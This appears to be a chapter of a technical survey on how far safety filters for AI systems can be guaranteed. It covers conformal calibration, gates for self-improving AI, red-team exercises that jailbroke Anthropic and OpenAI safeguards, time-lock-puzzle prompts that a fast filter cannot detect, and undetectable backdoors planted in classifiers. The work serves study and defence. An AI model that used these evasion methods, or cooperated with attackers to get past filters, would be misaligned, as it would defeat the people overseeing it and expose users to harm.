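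The same method can limit over-blocks if the operator calibrates on harmless examples. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) did this for email screening in *ConformalGuard*. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic language model, the over-block rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the miss rate rose from 6.2% to 12.5%. An operator can set the threshold to guarantee a limit on either error rate, but the other rate then depends on the classifier.

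### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The 1% in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The set actually drawn may happen to contain unusually obvious dangers, which would make the threshold too high.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate when examples are independent and no scores are tied. For each calibration score, the share of all dangerous items that score lower is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The filter's true miss rate is the k-th smallest of these n shares, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) derives this result in terms of coverage, which is one minus the miss rate. For n = 999 and k = 10, the miss rate averages 1%, but about 46% of calibration sets give a rate above 1%, and 90% give a rate between 0.54% and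 1.57%.

Ties can only lower the miss rate, since the filter blocks items whose scores equal the threshold. Ties are common when a language model supplies the score. Bista and colleagues found only 10 or 11 distinct values.

An operator who wants confidence in the result from the particular examples drawn can use a smaller k. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this kind of guarantee, which adds a second probability to account for the random choice of examples. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 1%, an operator with 999 examples has to use k = 5 instead of 10, which lowers the threshold and blocks more harmless items. For a limit of 0.1%, the same confidence requires 2,995 examples, as many as it would take to support that claim with a test that had no misses.

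A guarantee must also account for trying several thresholds and keeping the most convenient one. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters false claims out of the answers of models that read images. It tested each threshold separately at a 10% limit, but these tests supported only a looser limit of 17.0% for all the thresholds together.

### The price in safe actions refused

Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions calibrated filters refuse in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball toward a goal. The planner uses a world model, a network that compresses camera images and sensor readings into a list of numbers, called the latent, and predicts how the latent will change. In each episode a block sits at a random place in the maze, and only the camera images show where. The filter checks five pushes at a time, as one action, and brakes the ball if it refuses them. An action is hazardous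 if the pushes, or braking straight after them, would make the ball hit a wall or the block.

The study compares three designs. In the first, the classifier takes as input the latent of a world model trained without safety labels. In the second, the safety labels also help train the world model. The third trains the world model without safety labels but adds a separate encoder, trained only on those labels, to produce the filter's latent.

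If a latent leaves out the block's position, the filter can't distinguish two scenes that differ only in that position, so it must allow an action in both or refuse it in both. Mootz and colleagues measure how much a latent merges safe and dangerous cases by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. If a cell has 40 safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing all 40 safe actions too. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can refuse while still catching every recorded hazard.

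For each filter, they set δ to 2% and took one hazard from each of 598 episodes, which gives k = ⌊0.02 × 599⌋ = 11.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards passed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Block-caused hazards passed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

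All three filters missed about 2% of hazards, as the theory predicts, but the separate safety latent refused about half as many safe actions. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting something. With the separate safety latent, only 7% did. (For these runs with the planner, that filter used a slightly different classifier.)

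The overlap is more useful for ranking the designs than for predicting how many safe actions they will refuse. The trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests, because they can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. When Mootz and colleagues divided the latents into 200 cells instead of 100, the overlap fell to 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the safety latent.

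Refusals also depend on how well the classifier learns. The same kind of classifier refused more safe actions when it received the simulator's full state (25.9%) than when it received the safety latent, even though the full state contains everything, including the block's position. The safety latent's advantage disappeared at a looser limit of 20%, where all three filters refused about 4% of safe actions. These results come from one maze, and Mootz and colleagues trained each of the first two world models only once.

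### When new dangers differ from the old ones

The guarantee covers all hazards together, so a filter can meet the limit while missing a larger share of one kind of hazard. The table's row for block-caused hazards shows this. The filter on the planner's latent met the overall 2% limit because the block caused only a small share of the hazards, even though the filter could not tell apart the two scenes in any of 600 pairs that differed only in where the block was. In a maze where blocks caused all the hazards, the same filter would miss about 15% of them.

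A new kind of hazard has a similar effect. Suppose a text filter misses 1% of familiar dangerous requests and 40% of requests about a new type of fraud. If the new type makes up 5% of dangerous traffic, the overall miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or 2.95%, almost three times the limit.

The 1% limit does not apply to an adversary who rewords a request until it passes. The adversary is searching for a low score, so the final request is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration examples, and the adversary's chance of success could be close to 100%. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps only if future attacks resemble them.

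Even a non-adversarial planner breaks the assumption, because Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, whereas the planner chooses actions that lead to the goal. The low collision rates with the planner are therefore test results, which the 2% guarantee does not cover. They leave extending the guarantee to the planner's actions for future work.

Another problem is that calibration examples taken a fraction of a second apart in the same run are not independent, which is why Mootz and colleagues used one hazard per episode. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) treats a whole run as a single example. If f of N runs from random starting points enter a failure state, the chance that the next run does too is at most (f + 1)/(N + 1). With no failures in 999 runs, this bound is 0.1%.

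### Weighting and online adjustment

If the mix of hazards changes but the distribution of scores within each kind stays the same, an operator can reweight the calibration examples to match. Suppose fraud makes up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of the dangerous requests in live traffic. Each fraud example then gets a weight of 3, and every other example gets a weight of 0.78. The operator has to know the live mix, which is hard to measure when nobody sees the requests the filter misses. Unequal weights also make the estimate less precise. In this case, 1,000 weighted examples give about the same precision as 690 equally weighted ones.

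Calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of hazard and using the lowest one avoids the need to know the mix. The miss rate is then within the limit for every kind, and so for any mixture of them. But each kind needs a full calibration set, and the lowest threshold may block many more harmless items. Neither method helps with a hazard that is missing from the calibration data.

Online adjustment changes the threshold during operation. In their simulated car, Huriot and colleagues allow a margin for error in each safety score. After each step, the filter checks whether the score was too optimistic by more than that margin. It then updates a working error rate α_t:

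α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With α = 20% and λ = 0.05, an error lowers the working rate by 0.04, which widens the margin and makes the filter more cautious. A step without an error raises the rate by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. If the working rate starts at 20%, the share of errors after 600 steps must be within 2.8 percentage points of the target, even if the car's behaviour changes.

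When the experimenters disturbed the steering, online adjustment reduced the number of steps below the safety margin from 4.8 to 1.7 per run. The filter took control for 25.7 steps instead of 18.4.

Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It limits an average over time, so any particular step may still be unsafe. It also counts errors in the learned score, which may differ from real danger. Finally, it requires feedback after every decision. A car's camera provides this, but a text filter rarely receives feedback that a request it passed was dangerous.

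### How small miss rates add up

A filter that misses 0.1% of hazards has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of missing at least one in 1,000 independent hazards.

This calculation assumes that the miss rate is exactly 0.1%. An operator who calibrates with 999 examples and k = 1 knows only that it is 0.1% on average. At least one of 1,000 new hazards will pass if the lowest of all 1,999 scores belongs to a new hazard. If all the scores are exchangeable, this happens with probability 1,000/1,999, or about 50%. The expected number of misses is still one, but the misses are concentrated among operators who drew an unlucky calibration set. Reducing the chance of any miss to 5% would take 19,000 calibration examples.

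### Gates for endless self-improvement

If the decisions never end, any fixed miss rate eventually leads to a miss. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δ_n be the chance that the gate accepts the n-th change if that change is dangerous, and a_n the chance if it is safe. Scrivens requires the sum of the δ_n to be finite, so that there is some chance of never accepting a dangerous change, and the sum of the a_n to be infinite, so that improvement never stops. Scrivens claims that no classifier can meet both conditions, but that a gate that proves changes safe can.

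The proof relies on safe and dangerous changes looking partly alike to the classifier. Under that assumption,

a_n ≤ C · δ_n^β,

where C and β are constants that depend on the overlap, and β is less than 1. If δ_n shrinks like 1/n^p with p greater than 1, then a_n can be no larger than a multiple of 1/n^(pβ). Scrivens's assumptions allow a β for which pβ is also greater than 1, so the sum of the a_n is finite too.

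For a finite number of steps N, Scrivens gives an exact limit on the sum of the a_n when the scores of safe and dangerous changes form two bell curves of the same width:

U = N · Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + d)

B is the sum of the δ_n, d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For a million steps with B = 1 and d = 1, the limit is 87, compared with 500,000 for a verifier that accepts half of all safe changes.

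That gap depends heavily on the overlap. With d = 5, the same formula gives almost 600,000, which is more than the verifier's total. The result for an endless sequence also has an exception. Scrivens notes that if δ_n shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n ln² n), its sum is still finite but the proof no longer works, and the best classifier may meet both conditions. Scrivens also accepts that a classifier may be good enough for deployments of up to about 100 steps.

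The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), tests 18 classifier configurations on a 240-parameter controller that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. Three are gates designed for the task, and fifteen are standard classifiers that receive different descriptions of each change. All 18 fail, including one designed gate that accepted 37% of dangerous changes on average and another, retrained every 50 steps, that rejected every change after step 42.

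The fifteen standard classifiers were bound to fail this test because their thresholds were fixed, and any constant δ_n above zero has an infinite sum. The runs didn't test thresholds that become stricter over time, which is the case the theorem addresses.

Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller that stays at least a distance m from obstacles in a fixed set of scenarios. If changing the parameters by one unit of distance moves the robot's path by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe in those scenarios. In one run the verifier accepted all 500 proposed changes, with no false acceptances, but these changes were about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to judge. When Scrivens gave the verifier changes as large as those, it accepted none.

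The verifier's success also undermines the distinction between proof and classification. If every controller within a certain distance is safe, then a classifier that can read all the parameters could in principle learn the verifier's rule and distinguish at least some safe changes from dangerous ones. Ten of the fifteen standard classifiers received all 240 parameters, so they failed because they did not learn a suitable rule. The theorem does not show that this failure was inevitable.

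A gate can also reduce the overlap by collecting more evidence about each change. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out conditions for limiting the total error over a series of such decisions, including that each one uses fresh evaluations. For example, a gate with a total error budget of 5% could use half of it on the first change, a quarter on the second, and so on. If every dangerous change fails at least 1% of safety tests and safe changes never fail, the tenth change has to pass 988 independent tests and the hundredth about 7,200. This gate would accept every safe change and keep the total chance of accepting a dangerous one below 5%, no matter how many changes it evaluates.

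Those are strong assumptions, and the amount of testing required keeps rising. If safe changes also sometimes fail the tests, a gate with a shrinking error budget may stop accepting anything. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes such a gate and acknowledges that it may reject changes indefinitely.

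## Adversarial testing and what it cannot rule out

A test on random examples estimates how often a filter misses the dangerous requests that people usually send, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes. Suppose a filter passes one in 10,000 of the possible wordings of a dangerous request. A tester who tries 1,000 random wordings has a 90% chance of seeing no misses. An attacker who tries random wordings needs 10,000 attempts on average, which a program could make in a day. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. The attacker can then reuse the successful wording or share it.

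A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on the vast majority of questions in a domain. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because someone without scientific training who wants to make a weapon needs answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to them. In a red-team exercise, people look for such jailbreaks with the developer's permission, before real attackers find them.

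### Designing a red-team exercise

The result of an adversarial test depends heavily on what the attackers know. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deep access to its safeguards against biological misuse. The testers had unreleased prototypes and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. They could also read OpenAI's internal policy and its monitors' written reasoning, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that they could attack others separately. Failure by a team with this much help is stronger evidence that the safeguards work than failure by outsiders, though outsiders might need much longer to repeat a successful attack.

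Organisers also choose the questions that attackers must get answered. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the attackers' reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so a different choice of questions could have made the same filter look much better or worse. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

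Judging whether an attack succeeded takes care, because a vague answer to a weapons question may be harmless. Sharma and colleagues put each question to a version of the model without safety training and used its answers to list the key points. A language model then counted how many of these points each attacker's answer contained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the average for the version without safety training. This grading passes some harmless answers and fails some harmful ones, because it does not reliably separate general knowledge from usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful attackers had mainly exploited the grading, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

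How hard attackers try depends on money and feedback. The exercise offered up to $15,000 per report and paid out $95,000 in total. For most of the programme, attackers could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get. But they earned the reward once their answers had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to continue. Anthropic later raised the maximum to $35,000 and paid extra for answers with at least three quarters of the detail.

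### Anthropic's exercises of 2025 and 2026

For the 2025 exercise, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that these participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine reached that level on more than six questions, and none matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five.

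The filter in that exercise also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have deployed it. The exercise showed that a very strict classifier can resist many skilled people for a long time. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked over 95% of attacks of kinds missing from its training data, compared with 14% for the chatbot's own safety training. No human red team attacked this version, so the evidence of its robustness is weaker than for the first filter.

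Cunningham and colleagues attacked four later systems, each with eight target questions. The oldest has separate classifiers for questions and answers. The second reads each answer together with the conversation. The third uses a small classifier to decide which conversations a larger one should check, and the fourth uses a probe to make that decision. An attack is high-risk if it gets more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

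| System | Attack queries | High-risk attacks | Per thousand queries | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Whole-conversation classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

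In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, there was one high-risk success, which took 30 hours to find. No attacker got answers to all eight questions. The final system also adds much less computation than the oldest design. If the oldest design added about as much as the 2025 version did, the final one adds less than 1%.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the table suggests. The oldest and final systems had 14 high-risk attacks between them. If both were equally easy to break per query, there would be about a 15% chance that the final system would account for at most one of the 14. The exercises also differed in ways besides the filter. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave later attackers sample questions with their grading criteria, and the filters guarded different models. The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% compares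 different versions measured on different traffic. Anthropic's later build of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that drop came before the new designs.

The two-stage system is the clearest example of how these exercises can miss a flaw. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert red-teamers working outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools.

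### More recent tests

Government testers have continued to break new safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over several steps. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which may describe the same exercise, reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is short compared with Anthropic's figures, but it does not show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker, because the domains and the attackers' access and skill all differed.

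Laboratories also publish results on fixed collections of attacks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the higher rate, someone who drew 20 attacks at random from a large set like this one would still have an 83% chance of at least one success, if the results were independent. The figure covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI's separate classifiers might stop some of the attacks that Astra doesn't refuse.

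A fixed set of tests makes models easy to compare, and outsiders have started to publish such comparisons. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public tests with the company's own adversarial ones. The index counts both refusals of harmless requests and answers to harmful ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on both kinds of error when tested on difficult requests from live traffic and human red-teaming.

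Many tests send one prompt and grade one answer, which can miss harm that only appears over a conversation. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the post advises testing longer conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The post also criticises refusal rates as a measure. A model that refuses to talk about suicide at all would score well while failing a person who needs help.

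In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes an alternative to single-prompt tests. One language model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. This failure rate isn't comparable with one for single prompts, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. A model that fails on 2% of its answers, independently, would fail about 18% of ten-answer conversations. Kumari also notes that an automated grader may pass a harmful answer because the answer includes a warning.

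Cisco (2026), which sells security products, found that attacks over several turns succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every leading model it tested. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and used the same prompts, the success rate fell from 88.30% to 43.47%. These tests concern the models' own refusals, but they show why testers of a filter should use the settings that the operator will use.

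### What a failed attack is evidence of

If a team attacks a filter and finds nothing, the hours it spent can be used to estimate what an attack would cost people with similar skills, access and goals. If successes came at a constant average rate, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak would put that rate below one per 580 hours with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for test examples. At $100 an hour, a universal jailbreak would then cost an attacker at least $58,000 on average, which would deter most individuals but not a government.

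Even if it totals many hours, an exercise in which most people stop after a week of part-time work may reveal little about what one person could find by persisting for months. In the 2025 exercise, active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. The only universal jailbreak that Cunningham and colleagues' participants found against the whole-conversation classifier took 100 hours.

None of this gives a miss rate, the share of ordinary dangerous requests that the filter passes. A filter can resist universal jailbreaks and still miss many single questions. Sharma and colleagues try to connect the two with a rough model of a multi-step process. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If a ten-step process required a detailed answer at every step, the attacker would succeed 0.6% of the time. But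 this figure assumes that the steps are independent, and a real attacker can retry failed steps or find the missing answers elsewhere.

The rule for ending the exercise also affects the result. Suppose a filter breaks once per 200 hours of attack on average. A 100-hour exercise then has a 61% chance of finding nothing. If the developer responds to each break with a useless repair and runs the exercise again, the chance that at least one of three runs finds nothing is 94%. Publishing only that run would be misleading, so the developer should set the length in advance and report every run, including the attacks that led to repairs.

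A baseline helps to separate the filter's effect from the difficulty of the task. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different versions of the system:

- Without safety training or filters, about 16% of the prompts produced a harmful answer.
- With safety training, about 14% did.
- With a classifier on the questions as well, 2% did.
- With classifiers on both questions and answers, 0.5% did.

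So even a filter that did nothing would appear to stop 84% of these attacks. Many of the prompts were bad at getting harmful information, perhaps because attackers had changed the questions so heavily to get past the filter. Comparing how long attackers need across models is useful for the same reason. The UK institute's red team took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, and the two figures together show progress more clearly than the later one alone.

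Replaying old attacks after a repair is necessary, but it makes the new version look more robust than it is, because its developers know those attacks and nobody has yet adapted to the change. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved classifiers did better on the old prompts than the version people had attacked, but caution that this result may not be representative for that reason. People who know about the repair therefore need to attempt new attacks.

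Those attempts should target the whole service. One report in the 2025 exercise at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the apparent jailbreak came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens (pieces of words) reach the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed that error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that, in tests of the model's own behavior, the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

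### Prompts that a faster filter cannot recognise

Testing can't settle whether a future filter could stop every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no fast prompt filter can stop every attack. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has done a set amount of computing.

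The usual puzzle starts with a number n, the product of two secret primes. Opening it means squaring a number r again and again, t times in all, and keeping the remainder after division by n:

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n.

Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without the prime factors of n. Extra computers don't help either, because each squaring needs the result of the previous one. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, other people have to square ten times to reach the answer, 16. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 6 × 10. That remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16.

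In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful instruction in such a puzzle and hides it in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

The result requires secure time-lock puzzles, harmless prompts varied enough to hide a puzzle among them, and a model built to find such puzzles and follow the instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues concede that this model may be contrived, but note that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have led to real thefts, including one of over $60 million from users of the Ethereum network in 2016. That is a reason to take the theorem seriously, though it doesn't show that any chatbot in use has this weakness.

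This theorem doesn't apply to a filter that can spend as much computing time as the model, since that filter could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would need safeguards of its own, and that an operator who had it might as well use it in place of the untrusted model. This seems too strong, because a filter only has to give a verdict and may be easier to train and check than a model that has to do everything. But if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, or the attacker uses the model's public key, standard cryptographic assumptions rule out any efficient filter on prompts, even one that runs longer than the model. Both cases require a model that cooperates with attackers.

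Letting a filter read the answer as well as the prompt helps when the harm is plain, as in a recipe for a bomb. Ball and colleagues prove a separate limit for answers whose harm is hard to recognise. For any model, they construct a second model whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. An outside judge, whom neither the model nor the filter can consult, determines which answers are harmful. The theorem is therefore more relevant to a complex business plan with hidden consequences than to weapons instructions that an expert would recognise.

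An operator can also restrict what people may ask. If a system accepts only 50 fixed commands, users cannot hide a puzzle in a request. Probes also fall outside the first theorem, which covers only filters without access to the model's internals, because a probe reads the activations while the model runs. A probe may still miss the instruction.

### Behaviour hidden by the trainer

Ball and colleagues assume that the people who trained the filter are honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider classifiers trained by dishonest people. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could build in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change an application very slightly and have it approved. A guardrail classifier from an untrustworthy supplier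 could have the same kind of backdoor.

Anyone with the key to a backdoored classifier h can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h(x′) is the opposite of h(x). Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can tell h from an honestly trained classifier. They prove two results, one stronger than the other.

- For any classifier, a trainer can add a backdoor that people can't find by testing inputs. It relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree is infeasible.
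- For certain simple models built from random features, even someone with all the weights and training data can't detect the backdoor. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training.

The second result assumes that certain mathematical problems, including one about high-dimensional grids called lattices, are hard to solve. It covers two kinds of simple network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether it extends to other popular training methods. The first result is much more general, but someone who can inspect the program could find the signature check the trainer added.

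The first result means that a filter can still contain a backdoor even if its error rate is low and a long red-team exercise found nothing. The second also limits what proofs can do. Suppose an honest method produces a classifier whose answers never change under tiny changes to the input, and a dishonest version produces an indistinguishable classifier that lacks this robustness at every input. A sound verifier must never approve the dishonest classifier. If the verifier is also efficient, it must withhold approval from almost all the honest ones too, because otherwise its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds.

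Controlling the training avoids this problem. The client can supply the random numbers, or several parties can generate them together, in which case only one of them needs to be honest. The supplier can then prove that it ran the agreed computation. Producing such a proof currently takes much more computation than the training itself. These proofs are most useful when the supplier provides only the computing power. If the client depends on the supplier to choose the method, there may be no agreed computation to check against.

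Treatments after training are less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive a little more training by the client. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the client knows how large the attacker's changes to the input may be. But an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it, and enough noise to stop a determined attacker may make the classifier useless.

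### Programs that no program can predict

AI agents raise an older problem because they write and run their own programs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every question about what a program computes, except those with the same answer for all programs. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies both results to agents.

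If an agent runs a harmless program p and then, if p ever stops, a dangerous program q, predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether p stops. No general method can do this. Every predictor is also wrong about some agent, because one can build an agent that runs the predictor on the agent's own description, then runs the dangerous program if the verdict is "safe" and the harmless one if it is "unsafe".

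These proofs assume unlimited memory and time, and a method that must give the right answer for every agent. With fixed limits on both memory and time, a computer could in principle check every case. Franco and Gershenson prove that this bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length. All known methods for such problems take exponentially long in the worst case, though many particular agents may be easy to check.

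The argument has even less bearing on a guardrail classifier that reads a text of limited length and returns a score, since running the classifier on that text always shows what score it will return, though not whether the score is right. For agents, a checker can remain sound if it may answer "don't know" and block whatever it can't prove safe. An operator could, for example, allow only a short list of programs that people have verified, with a time limit on each. Franco and Gershenson warn that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together, so the operator would also have to verify how the programs interact. The agent also couldn't use any harmless program that isn't on the list.

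## Proving properties of a trained classifier

Verifying a trained classifier starts with a mathematical statement about its scores. For a filter that blocks any score of at least τ, the statement to prove is

f(x) ≥ τ for every x in R,

where f(x) is the score of input x, and R is a region of inputs that the filter should block. A single input in R with a lower score is a counterexample and refutes the statement. If a sound verifier confirms the statement, no attacker can find a miss inside R, however long they search. They may still find one outside it, so the choice of region matters as much as the proof.

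### Interval bounds and branching

Many neural networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a tiny network with two of them:

y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y is never negative.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can take and passes these ranges forward. For example, suppose a network computes 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is that its output is never negative. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method gives the output a lowest value of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and a highest value of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. The output does lie within this range, but the range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't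 prove the property.

The range is too wide because the method lets both ReLUs equal 1 at once, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Branching fixes this by splitting the region at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, so y is between 0 and 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero, and y is again between 0 and 1. The two halves cover every case, which proves that y ≥ 0.

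If the property were y ≥ 0.1, no amount of splitting would prove it, because y is 0 when x is 1. A verifier could then report x = 1 as a counterexample.

In the worst case, splitting doubles the number of cases for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, so 300 such ReLUs give 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers avoid most of this work because they stop splitting a branch once its bounds show whether the property holds there.

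### Tighter bounds and exact solvers

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the input. If the input x of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these two limits, x cancels and the total is 1. This proves that y ≥ 0 without any splitting.

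Larger networks usually need both techniques. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts α for each ReLU to tighten the bound, then branches if the bound is still too loose. Other verifiers use shapes called zonotopes, which also record how quantities vary together. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that simplifying these shapes saves time but loosens the bounds.

An exact solver treats the problem as a search. For each ReLU, it introduces a switch a that is either 0 or 1, and it describes the output z with four inequalities:

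z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ x − l(1 − a).

These force z to equal x if a is 1, and to equal 0 if a is 0. The solver then looks for switch settings and an input that together give a score below the threshold. In the example, it would find that both switches can be on only when x is 0, and y is then 1. Some solvers also record why a combination of switches failed, so they can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

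The 2017 paper that introduced Reluplex, one of the first such solvers, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof shows that a network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses. For the clause "A or B or not C", for example, let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

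is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Adding these terms for all the clauses gives a total that is zero only if every clause is true. Further ReLUs can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether the total can reach zero could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that can. This is a result about the worst case, and many trained networks are much easier to verify.

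### What verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, which attracted 11 teams in 2026, up from 8 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In 2026, teams earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table shows its results on some of them.

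| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

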